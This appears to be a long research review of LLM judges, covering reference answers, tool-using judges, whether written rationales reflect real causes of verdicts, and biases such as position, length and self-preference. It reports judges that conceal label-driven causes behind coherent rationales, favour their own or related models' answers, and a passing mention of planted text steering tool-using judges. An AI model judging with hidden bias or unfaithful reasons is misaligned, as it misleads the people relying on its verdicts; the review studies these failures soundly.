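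The two studies may disagree about summaries because their judges give different kinds of verdict. A judge that checks sentences one by one may flag every fact that the reference lacks. When a judge compares two summaries, both probably contain such facts, so the effect may partly cancel out. In Shi and colleagues' test, references also mainly helped weak judges. Mistral-7B improved from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama-3.1-70B, the best judge without a reference, went from 85.6% to 85.9%. A reference from a stronger model gives a weak judge information that a strong judge mostly has already.

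### Judges that overrule the reference

A judge's own opinion can act as a hidden reference. On the single-answer questions, Kumar and colleagues found that a judge without the source flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question, but only 20% when it saw the answer alone. The question may have led the judge to settle on an answer of its own and reject anything else. (The two prompts also differed in wording, so this is not certain.)

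Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested what happens when this opinion conflicts with a reference that the judge has been told to follow. They took questions from four datasets and replaced the correct reference with a wrong one. For a question about a goalkeeper, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with either Jens Lehmann, a plausible alternative, or Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. They then wrote one answer to match each reference. The judge was supposed to accept whichever answer matched the reference it was given, even if that reference was wrong.

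The table shows how far accuracy fell on science questions, in percentage points, when a wrong reference replaced the correct one.

| Judge | Unrelated wrong reference | Plausible wrong reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8 | 13.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B, with reasoning | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

With an unrelated reference, GPT-4o was right 49.8% of the time, no better than chance. Most of the judges' errors came from rejecting answers that matched the reference. The judges could follow the instructions, because their accuracy barely fell when the replacement reference was the answer they would have given themselves. Accuracy fell more when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and more for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly.

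Firmer instructions to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points with unrelated references but reduced it to 17.8 with plausible ones. GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen did much better, so newer judges may have less of this problem. However, none of the 13 judges in the study is newer than GPT-5.

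A judge can be right to overrule a reference, since the reference may contain a mistake. But a user who sees only the verdict can't tell whether the judge relied on the reference or on its own knowledge. This matters most when the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date, for example after a change of government.

A judge that follows references faithfully has the opposite weakness. It may detect an absurd reference, but it will probably accept a subtly wrong one and then reject correct answers. A bad reference can therefore be worse than none, and references need checking even when the judge is very good.

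### Judges that gather their own evidence

Sometimes nobody has collected the evidence a judge needs. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that look for it themselves. The survey distinguishes two kinds of missing evidence. One is the state of a computer system, such as whether an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) saved the file it reported saving. The other is a fact outside the judge's knowledge, such as the current recommended dose of a drug.

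Such a judge chooses a check, runs it, adds the result to its evidence, and then chooses another check or gives its verdict. The simplest systems follow a fixed sequence, while others search only when the evidence looks weak or use each result to choose the next check. Running code and searching are the most common tools among the 34 judges whose tools You and colleagues counted. Some judges also query databases, inspect parts of an image or operate a program through its screen.

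Running code helps, for example, when a user asks for a letter in capitals in which O appears at least 40 times. Without running code, Qwen3-8B counted 23 Os in the first response and 20 in the second, but chose the second for supposedly having more. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced TIR-Judge, which wrote a few lines of code to check the same responses. The code counted 58 and 60 and found that the second response was not entirely in capitals, so TIR-Judge correctly chose the first.

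Access to code alone did not make Qwen3-8B a better evaluator. On a set of comparisons with known correct answers, it scored 65.5% without code and 65.7% with it. On a test of instruction following, code lowered its score from 61.3% to 52.5%. After reinforcement learning on when and how to use code, it scored 75.7% on the comparisons and 68.9% on instruction following. A version with the same training but no code did worse on reasoning and instruction following, though slightly better on chat and safety, which require little computation.

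Inspecting the results matters even more when the output is an agent's work. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 516 records of agents searching the web, changing files and databases, or editing office documents. For the last two kinds of task, a program replayed the agent's actions to restore the system's final state, which the judge could then examine. The table gives F1 scores, which are high only if a judge accepts most of the successful attempts and few of the failed ones.

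| Judge | Reading the record only | With tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | not tested |

DeepSeek with tools did slightly better than Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge without them. Tools raised GPT-5-mini's score by 31 points on slide presentations but only 2 on one type of database. More rounds of inspection improved the results, but more reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5-mini scored 76.0 with medium reasoning effort and 73.8 with high.

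Gathering evidence helps less when the judge already has what it needs. You et al. compared five tool-using or multi-part judges with three ordinary reasoning judges on benchmarks of fixed response pairs. On RM-Bench, TIR-Judge scored 83.7% and the best ordinary judge 73.9%, but the other four tool-using or multi-part judges scored between 50.2% and 66.9%. On JudgeBench, the best ordinary judge scored a point higher than TIR-Judge. The judges were built on different models, so these results do not isolate the effect of tools, and many of the pairs give a judge little reason to look for evidence.

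TIR-Judge took no longer than comparable judges because its training favoured short solutions with few tool calls, but the office tasks required a separate cloud machine for each record. You et al. warn that an early mistake, such as a poor search, can cause errors in every later step. A judge that opens files and web pages may encounter text planted there to influence its verdict, and one that can run commands may change the system it is inspecting. A judge that stores evidence for later cases may leak private information.

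### Choosing the input

The condition at the start of this section suggests that the judge should see anything that could change the correct verdict. The information needed depends on the task.

| Task | What the judge needs |
| --- | --- |
| Question with one correct answer | a checked reference answer |
| Summary or answer based on documents | the source, or the parts closest to each claim, but no reference summary |
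| Work that must follow instructions or a policy | every requirement, including any the user did not write, and code for whatever can be counted |
| Work done by an agent | the resulting files, records or screens, or tools to inspect them |
| Comparison of open-ended responses | the request and the criteria, plus a strong reference if the judge is weak |
| Facts that may have changed | recent evidence, or the means to search for it |

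A judge may not use the material it is given. Developers could check whether it does by adapting Khanbayov and Kurban's image-editing test to documents.

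## Do written reasons make a verdict easier to check?

Suppose two answers explain how to hard-boil an egg, and both say to boil it for ten minutes. Answer A is labeled "written in 2025" and Answer B is labeled "written in 1950". A judge prefers Answer A and writes, "Answer A gives an exact cooking time, while Answer B leaves the reader to guess." When a tester swaps the labels, the judge prefers Answer B.

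The rationale is clear, and readers can tell from it that the judge chose A. But it is false. Both answers give the time, and the judge chose A because of the date label. Li and colleagues hoped that explanations would make Auto-J's verdicts more dependable. Whether explanations do this depends on which of four qualities they have.

| Quality of the rationale | How to test it | Egg example |
| --- | --- | --- |
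| It reads well | ask people to rate it | yes |
| It implies the verdict | hide the verdict and ask a reader to work it out | yes |
| Its claims are true of the outputs | compare them with the outputs | no |
| It reflects what caused the verdict | change a possible cause and see whether the verdict changes | no |

A reader with only the rationale can check the first two. Checking the claims also requires the outputs and often the source, and finding the cause requires an experiment.

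### Coherent reasons for wrong verdicts

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. For each pair, an annotator chose the better response or a tie on five criteria, including relevance and truthfulness, and wrote a reason for each choice. Twelve models then judged the same pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 did best.

The researchers showed readers 390 of the judges' rationales, without the request or the responses, and asked which response each rationale favoured. When a judge had disagreed with the annotator, the readers recovered the judge's wrong verdict from 87% of the rationales and the annotator's verdict from 2%. In most of the remaining cases, they couldn't tell. The readers were good at this task, recovering the right preference from 99% of human-written rationales. An automatic method recovered the wrong verdict from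 only 70% of the rationales where the judge had disagreed with the annotator, and the right one from 14%, so it made the judges' rationales look less consistent with their verdicts than they were.

The 2% was bound to be low, because a rationale that clearly supports one verdict can't also support another. The 87% is more informative. If judges wrote muddled reasons whenever they were wrong, a careful reader could catch many errors from the rationale alone, but at most 13% of these rationales were muddled.

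"Wrong" here means that the judge disagreed with one annotator, whose work a second person had reviewed, so some of these verdicts were probably reasonable. On 8.9% of comparisons, the five best judges agreed with each other but not with the annotator. In 57% of those cases, the judges picked a winner where the annotator saw a tie, and it is easy to write a coherent argument for a slight preference.

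The rationales for wrong verdicts did cover the annotators' reasons less well, scoring 21 to 23 out of 100, compared with 36 to 39 for correct verdicts. But nobody can see that difference without the annotators' reasons.

Asking for reasons did not reliably improve the verdicts either. Writing reasons raised the average F1 score by 1.4 points when judges rated all five criteria at once, but lowered it by 1.5 points when they rated each criterion separately. The whole gain came from three weak models, which also became better at returning a verdict that a program could read. Six of the other nine judges did worse. Reasoning first greatly improved JudgeBench scores in Subramanian's test, but the rationales here averaged only 33 or 65 words, depending on the setup, which leaves little room to work out a correct answer.

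### Right verdicts for poor reasons

A user asked for powerful ads for a product called Tips. The ads were to say that playing in advance relieves stress and to stay within a "count limit" of 100. Response A left out the product's name, added hashtags and exceeded 100 characters. Response B named the product and kept to the limit but left out the idea of playing in advance. Human experts preferred B, and so did two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini.

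Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared the models' reasons with the four points on the experts' list. o3 found three of them and o3-mini found none. o3-mini praised B for its emoji, its clear labels and a heading that described the ads as "Under 100 Characters", but it apparently didn't count the characters.

Wang and colleagues turned this comparison into a measure called rationale consistency. They used GPT-5 to split each of 1,000 examples of expert feedback from HelpSteer3 into separate reasons and drop the vague ones. The judge lists its five main reasons, and another model scores from 0 to 1 how fully each human reason appears on that list. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason, so one broad complaint can't count several times.

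rationale consistency = average over examples of (total matching score / number of human reasons)

For the ads, o3 scores 3/4 = 0.75 and o3-mini scores 0.

Across 19 models, the best rationale consistency score was only about 0.4. o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash matched Gemini 3 Pro in accuracy but gave far fewer of the reasons humans gave. *KWBench* and Patel and colleagues both use Gemini 3 Flash as a judge, but they give it written criteria, so it doesn't have to decide what matters.

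A judge can score low even when its reasons are true, because a valid reason that the experts didn't mention gets no credit, and a judge that gives five reasons can't match all of a list of seven. The measure's ranking of models seems fairly stable. Scores hardly changed with a different matching model, and the ranking was similar on creative writing judged by other annotators. Wang and colleagues call a correct verdict with poor reasons "deceptive alignment", a term usually used for models that hide their aims, but their results show only superficial judging.

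Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. One model's rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Multiplying the reward for a correct verdict by a score for matching the human reasons raised rationale consistency to 0.37 and almost eliminated one-sided praise. Rewarding the reasons alone failed because the model started to give verdicts that contradicted them.

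### Training the steps as well as the verdict

Expert reasons are expensive to collect, and matching them doesn't test every claim a judge makes. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, introduced STEP-GRM, a generative reward model that learns from an automatic check of each step. Given a request and two responses, it writes a rubric, decides for each criterion whether A is better, B is better or they tie, and then picks an overall winner. If training rewards only the winner, a model can choose one for its length or style and fill in the other verdicts to match. STEP-GRM's training works as follows:

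1. A much larger model writes evaluations in this format, and the developers keep those whose winner matches the known preference. STEP-GRM learns to imitate 20,000 of them.
2. The developers cut another 10,000 evaluations into questions about a single criterion and train a separate checker on these. The checker sees the request, both responses and one criterion, but not the rest of the rubric or the overall winner. It doesn't change after this step.
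3. In reinforcement learning, STEP-GRM writes its own rubrics and verdicts, and the checker judges each criterion independently.
4. STEP-GRM receives a reward that combines the winner, the criteria and the format.

The reward is

R = R_out + R_crit + 0.2 × R_fmt

Here R_out is 1 if the winner is right and 0 otherwise, R_crit is the share of criteria on which STEP-GRM matches the checker, and R_fmt rewards the correct format. Suppose the rubric has four criteria, and the checker rates response A better on two, response B better on one, and the two tied on the last. If STEP-GRM correctly picks A but marks A as better on all four, it receives 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7. Matching the checker on every criterion would raise this to 2.2. Without R_crit, both evaluations would receive the same reward.

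Training also aims to improve the criteria STEP-GRM chooses. The model is given its own evaluation again, along with a good reference rubric, and training reinforces the wording that the rubric makes more likely. Once trained, STEP-GRM needs neither the checker nor a reference rubric.

The next table shows the results on held-out examples from HelpSteer3.

| Training | Correct winner | Match with human criteria | Correct verdict on a criterion |
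| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 72.8% | 30.2% | 58.6% |
| Reward for the winner only | 74.9% | 27.4% | 54.3% |
| STEP-GRM without the checker | 75.6% | 32.5% | 56.5% |
| STEP-GRM without reference rubrics | 76.2% | 28.8% | 63.4% |
| Full STEP-GRM | 76.7% | 35.3% | 65.8% |

When training rewarded only picking the correct winner, the model got better at picking winners but worse at judging its own criteria, a decline that a developer tracking only accuracy would have missed. The checker mainly improved the verdicts on single criteria, and the reference rubrics mainly improved the choice of criteria. Improving the reasons did not lower accuracy here, although a scalar reward model that writes no reasons still scores higher than STEP-GRM on RewardBench.

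About a third of the verdicts on single criteria were still wrong. The last column also covers only criteria that matched a human one, so it doesn't test reasons that no person had raised. A model, Qwen3.5-Plus, did the matching and scoring. The checker doesn't need to be large, since one with four billion parameters and the right training led to better results than one with 32 billion that lacked that training.

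STEP-GRM's reward doesn't require the winner to follow from the criteria, so a model could match the checker's verdict on every criterion and still pick a winner that those verdicts don't support. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) score this link directly in *Judging the Justification*. They treat a rationale as a "decision certificate", an argument that should establish its verdict, and give it three scores between 0 and 1 without using any human reasons.

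Soundness measures whether the evidence supports the rationale's claims and whether those claims follow from one another. A conclusion can score no higher than its weakest premise. Coverage measures how fully the rationale addresses the issues that matter, using a list from a model that hasn't seen the rationale. Decision support measures whether the verified claims would settle the verdict even if everything the rationale leaves out favoured the other response.

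For general requests, correctness and following instructions are each weighted 30%, completeness 25% and clarity 15%. Suppose a rationale shows that A is better on the first two and doesn't mention the others. In the worst case, A leads by 0.60 to 0.40, a margin of 0.20, and decision support is (1 + 0.20)/2 = 0.60. If the rationale shows only that A is more correct, A could trail by 0.40, and decision support falls to 0.30. The overall score is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, so one very low score pulls it down sharply. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43, while their ordinary average is 0.63.

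For each training example, the researchers sampled eight judgments. They trained the judge to prefer correct verdicts over wrong ones and, when all eight were correct, to prefer the best-justified verdict over the worst-justified. Reasons that didn't follow from their premises fell from 21.5% to 3.3%, but vague claims that one response was more correct fell only from 35.0% to 25.1%. The judge's reasons also became more similar to human reasons, even though its training used none.

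In another test, the researchers changed one important issue in each response. A judge based on Llama-3.1-8B updated its assessment in 64.5% of cases before the training and 88.9% after. For a judge based on Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from 87.2% to 93.4%. This is good evidence that the rationales depend on what the responses contain, though Sun, Bai and colleagues acknowledge that it does not establish how the judge reached its verdict.

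### Causes that the rationale leaves out

Researchers test whether something outside the text caused a verdict by keeping the text the same and changing what surrounds it. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached false labels to responses. Two judges consistently favoured responses labelled 2025 over those labelled 1950, and responses labelled as a human's over those labelled as a model's. Their rationales never mentioned the labels.

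*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) repeated the experiment with more judges and more kinds of label. On factual questions, judges occasionally acknowledged a label that had influenced them. On creative writing, the labels changed more verdicts and the judges rarely mentioned them. Labels about ethnicity made little difference. The judges included the older models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the rates may be different for current models.

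People also leave out causes of their decisions when they explain them. *Judge AI* (2026) discusses an experiment in which 31 human judges decided an appeal. Sympathy for the defendant seemingly influenced their decisions, but none of the written reasons it examined mentioned sympathy. In three cases, a judge decided to reverse a conviction but gave reasons that supported upholding it, so people's reasons don't always imply their verdict either.

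Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether a stricter procedure makes judges less sensitive to labels. Five small open models compared pairs of summaries that had the same content and came from one model. The judges first saw false labels and then the true ones. When they gave a verdict immediately, they changed it after the correction in 76% to 85% of cases. Telling them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before giving a verdict barely helped.

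A procedure called Proof-Before-Preference reduced these changes to between 5% and 22%. The judge first writes notes on each criterion, quoting the passages that support them, without giving a verdict. It must then base its scores and verdict on these notes alone, and can't revise them. Part of the improvement comes from ties, which the judges declared for 82% to 94% of the near-equal pairs. A tie is the right verdict for those pairs, but a judge that declares ties too readily would also look stable.

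Criteria without fixed evidence can make verdicts worse. When Tapwal and colleagues padded a summary with redundant text, judges that only had to consider the criteria favoured it more than judges that answered immediately did. The criteria may have given the judges more ways to credit the padding, for example as completeness. The study covered only summaries and reported no confidence intervals.

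### Predicting the next verdict

If a rationale reflects how a judge decides, a reader should be able to use it to predict other verdicts. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this property counterfactual simulatability. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the second answer is correct.

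In one example, GPT-4 said that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Muslim countries don't commonly eat pork. When asked whether pork belly was hard to find there, it said no. The explanation was sensible and factually accurate, but a reader relying on it would have predicted the wrong answer to the second question.

In the test, a model writes new questions related to the explanation, a reader predicts the answer wherever the explanation implies one, and the researchers compare these predictions with the model's actual answers.

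precision = correct predictions / questions for which the reader can make a prediction

generality = 1 − average similarity between those questions

If a reader uses an explanation to predict six of ten new verdicts and gets three of the six right, the explanation's precision is 0.5. An explanation is more general when it applies to a wider variety of questions.

GPT-4's precision was 81% to 84% on yes-or-no questions and 92% to 93% when it judged which response people would prefer. The second result is less certain because GPT-4 also stood in for the human readers, who had agreed only weakly with one another. Readers can guess some verdicts without an explanation, so precision doesn't show how much the explanation helped. Writing the explanation before the answer made no clear difference.

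The correlation between an explanation's precision and how plausible people found it was almost zero (0.01 to 0.02). Training a judge to write explanations that people like may therefore not make the judge more predictable.

*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapted the test to longer outputs by checking whether each point in an explanation also applied to the next output. For GPT-4 Turbo, precision was 0.81 to 0.89 on news summaries and 0.51 to 0.59 on medical suggestions. An explanation such as "include the key event" carries over to other articles, while medical advice depends on the details of each case. A judge's reasons may likewise predict its other verdicts better on style than on specialised facts, though neither study tested this.

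### Whether reasons help people catch errors

Most experiments with human readers concern a model's answers rather than its verdicts on other models' outputs. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, came closest to testing a judge. Their evaluator searched the web to decide whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual human raters. The researchers then gave raters different parts of its output, focusing on 280 sentences for which the evaluator had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time.

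Raters who saw the evaluator's evidence, reasoning and verdicts were right on 86% of the sentences it had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. On the sentences it had got wrong, they did significantly worse than raters without help. Showing raters only search results and quoted evidence raised accuracy to 79.3% where the evaluator was right and did not lower accuracy where it was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). This was the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. Showing raters two opposing arguments made no significant difference, whether the evaluator was right or wrong.

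Other studies found similar results. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that explanations helped people check claims faster and more accurately on average, but when the explanation was wrong, people were less accurate than those who had no help. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that people who saw a model's explanation decided quickly but trusted it too much, especially for long answers. People who saw retrieved passages worked faster than those with the full document and did about as well.

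*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared four kinds of help on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and found more benefit.

| What people saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Predicted probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
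| Model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The model's explanations helped people both accept right answers and reject wrong ones, though people still missed more than half of the AI's errors. One possible reason for the difference is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to check an argument, while checking a fact requires outside evidence. That can't be the whole explanation, because Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) reported in *Arguments that Alter Minds* that model-written arguments changed how plausible people found answers to common-sense questions, which need no special knowledge. The arguments influenced language models similarly, so a second judge that reads the first one's reasons may repeat its error.

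*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on wrong answers, but that inconsistencies in an explanation could reduce this reliance. The *PRIMEAPE* results suggest that readers will seldom see such inconsistencies in a judge's explanations. Training a judge to write more coherent rationales could make its errors harder to spot, unless the training also makes its claims more accurate.

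Raters need less help as they gain experience. When Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with more experienced raters from the same pool, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the low-confidence sentences, quoted evidence no longer helped, and seeing the evaluator's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made raters less accurate than they were alone.

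## How can one tell whether an evaluator's verdicts deserve trust?

A developer who tests only whether a judge repeats its verdicts could mistake a bad judge for an excellent one. Suppose a judge always picks the response shown first and reports 95% confidence every time. It always gives the same verdict on the same input, but it agrees with people only about half the time, so its confidence is far too high. It also changes every verdict when a tester swaps the two responses.

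Developers therefore need to measure separately an evaluator's agreement with people or known answers, its consistency across repeated runs, its calibration, and whether its verdicts change with features that should not matter, such as order, length or the author's name.

### An audit of 21 judges

The largest audit so far is *Reliability without Validity*, by Norman, Rivera and Hughes. In March and April 2026 they collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges made by nine providers, using three benchmarks of paired responses. MT-Bench records which chat response experts preferred, with ties allowed. JudgeBench tests objective correctness, and RewardBench pairs a chosen response with a rejected one. The table shows raw agreement with the labels, followed by Cohen's kappa, for five of the judges.

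| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9%, 0.51 | 96.4%, 0.84 | 95.6%, 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8%, 0.49 | 95.6%, 0.88 | 94.3%, 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6%, 0.46 | 81.2%, 0.61 | 94.0%, 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1%, 0.47 | 66.4%, 0.28 | 89.2%, 0.77 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0%, 0.41 | 64.5%, 0.29 | 82.9%, 0.62 |

On MT-Bench, kappa was 33 to 41 points lower than raw agreement for all 21 judges. The average drop was 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues attribute the MT-Bench drop to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because there are three possible labels. But correcting a raw agreement of 85% for that much chance agreement gives a kappa of about 0.78, and the kappas were mostly below 0.50. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from comparisons that people called a tie, which raw agreement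 leaves out and kappa appears to include. With chance agreement of one third, a kappa of 0.48 means the judge and the experts agreed on only about 65% of all comparisons.

The judges' ranking also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B was 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. (The paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places, but its full ranking shows this shift of 15.) Eleven judges moved by at least four places, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were in the top four on all three benchmarks.

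One reason is that the judges' kappas on MT-Bench are close together, ranging from 0.38 to 0.51, so a tiny difference can move a judge several places in the ranking. On JudgeBench they range from 0.27 to 0.88. Three generations of OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, scored 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46 on MT-Bench but 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61 on JudgeBench. The benchmarks also test different abilities, and a judge can predict which answer people will like without being able to tell which is correct.

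### Judges that repeat the same bias

Norman and colleagues had most of the judges evaluate each pair of responses three to five times in each order. They measured repeatability with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the verdicts never change. Position bias is the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that favour one position, so a bias of 0.19 means one position wins about 69% of the time. The flip rate is the share of pairs for which swapping the responses changes the verdict.

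| Judge | Repeatability | Position bias | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

On MT-Bench, the two most repeatable judges also had the strongest position bias. MiniMax M2.7 shows why the flip rate is needed as well. It had almost no position bias overall, but it changed nearly as many verdicts as Qwen when the answer order was swapped, because its changes went in both directions and largely cancelled out. Some of these changes were probably random, since it also changed verdicts when the order stayed the same.

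Other 2026 results on position bias vary widely. In the multilingual comparisons of Mikhailov and colleagues, only 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same when the outputs were swapped, and the bias was stronger for relevance than for naturalness. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that when judges had to pick a winner, 24% to 53% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that position bias had nearly disappeared in that year's judges, though length still affected them. The choice of judges may explain some of the variation, and so may how close the paired outputs were in quality, because a judge that must choose between two equally good summaries has little besides their order to base its verdict on.

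Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation (below 0.011) between the verdicts and the difference in length between the responses. But zero correlation is not necessarily the right target, because people often prefer longer responses too. Mikhailov and colleagues found that, on the same pairs, judges chose the longer response 64.9% of the time and people chose it 60.2% of the time. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, since longer responses also differ in content.

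Norman and colleagues recommend a minimum validation protocol before anyone deploys a judge:

1. Report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha next to any raw agreement figure, and treat it as the main result.
2. Show the judge every pair in both orders, and report the position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, and make sure the software does not simply return a stored answer.
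4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
5. If repeatability exceeds 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The 0.10 limit is generous, since a judge that picks the same position 59% of the time would pass. A developer whose judge gives scores should also compute AUC within each question, for the reason given earlier. Norman and colleagues used one prompt, tested only English text, and turned off or minimised the judges' reasoning, so the figures may differ for judges that reason before answering. The protocol also does not cover deliberate manipulation, to which judges are vulnerable.

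### Calibration

The protocol leaves out calibration because most providers in the audit did not reveal the probabilities their models assign to each token. Those probabilities can also be a poor guide. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared them with probabilities that a judge wrote out in its response, on 490 pairs of responses. Response A was better only 61% of the time when its token probabilities averaged 98%, and 76% of the time when the written probabilities averaged 88%. The average error was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for written ones. Token probabilities may be so extreme because they reflect the model's confidence after it has chosen an answer.

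Developers can improve a judge's calibration with a small set of human labels. One method estimates the probability that people agree with the judge's choice between two responses as σ(β|s|), where s is the difference between the judge's scores for the two responses, σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, and β is fitted to the labels. If β is 0.5, a difference of 2 points gives a probability of 73%. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) found that such probabilities roughly matched human agreement for most judges and datasets, but it fitted β separately for each combination of judge and dataset. A value fitted on one task may not work on another, which *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) treats as a distinct type of failure.

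### Preference for a judge's own answers

If a judge ranks its own answers first, it may be biased, or its answers may be the best. To tell which, researchers have different judges evaluate the same answers.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

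answer rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the judge that wrote it

Suppose a judge ranks its own answer 2nd, while the other judges rank it 4th on average. The judge's bias is the difference, +2. An answer's quality doesn't by itself raise this number, because the other judges would also rank a good answer highly.

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol (2.94) and smallest for Qwen 3.8 27B (0.32). Simpler measures were misleading. The Qwen model ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of competing answers, so it looked unbiased, but the other judges ranked them even lower. GPT-5.6 Terra was a strict marker, so it gave its own answers lower scores than other judges did, yet it ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers.

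Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the others. This was mostly because its answers were good, since the other judges also rated them best overall. Its bias of 0.97 was nearly the largest possible, because the other judges already ranked its answers about 2nd and it could only move them up to 1st. The measure may therefore understate bias in the strongest models.

The effect was about the same without a rubric (1.26 places) and about half as large in simulated patient consultations. Because the judges were compared with other models and the doctors' review was still incomplete, the effect does not prove that the judges were wrong about their own answers. A model that favors thorough answers, for example, will both write them and rank them highly.

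### Preference for a model family

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied whether judges favour other models from their own family. Four older open models compared responses from smaller models in the same four families, so no judge saw its own writing. A simple measure of bias is how much more often a judge picks its own family than other families, but this mostly reflected the quality of each family's responses (the correlation was 0.95). Qwen looked strongly biased (by 16 points) and Yi looked unbiased, mostly because Qwen wrote good responses and Yi did not.

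The next table keeps the family being judged fixed. A win counts as 1, and a tie or a verdict that changes with the order counts as 0.5.

| Family being judged | Share of wins from its own family's judge | Average share from the other judges | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
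| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

Qwen and Yi were equally biased. The average difference was 6.7 points, and it did not shrink when Awuni and colleagues accounted for human judgments of quality. It may be an underestimate, because more than half the verdicts changed with the order of the answers, and counting these verdicts as ties hides any preference in them. Mikhailov and colleagues found that newer judges preferred related models by 5 to 11 points in nine of 12 combinations of judge and generating model.

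Familiarity may explain much of this. The judges assigned about twice as much probability to each token in text from their own model family as to each token in text from other families. Adjusting for this difference reduced the measured preference by 61%, though that does not establish that familiarity caused the preference.

### Labels that name the author

If familiar writing causes the preference, it should disappear when there is no writing to recognise. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having ten models each choose 20 story elements, such as events or characters, from a list of 200. Each model's choices followed a recognisable pattern, but all the models chose from the same sentences, so the selections contained no trace of their writing styles. The models then rated the selections from 1 to 7.

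Without labels, Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models' selections, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, judges' average preference for their own selections was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when the researchers excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores.

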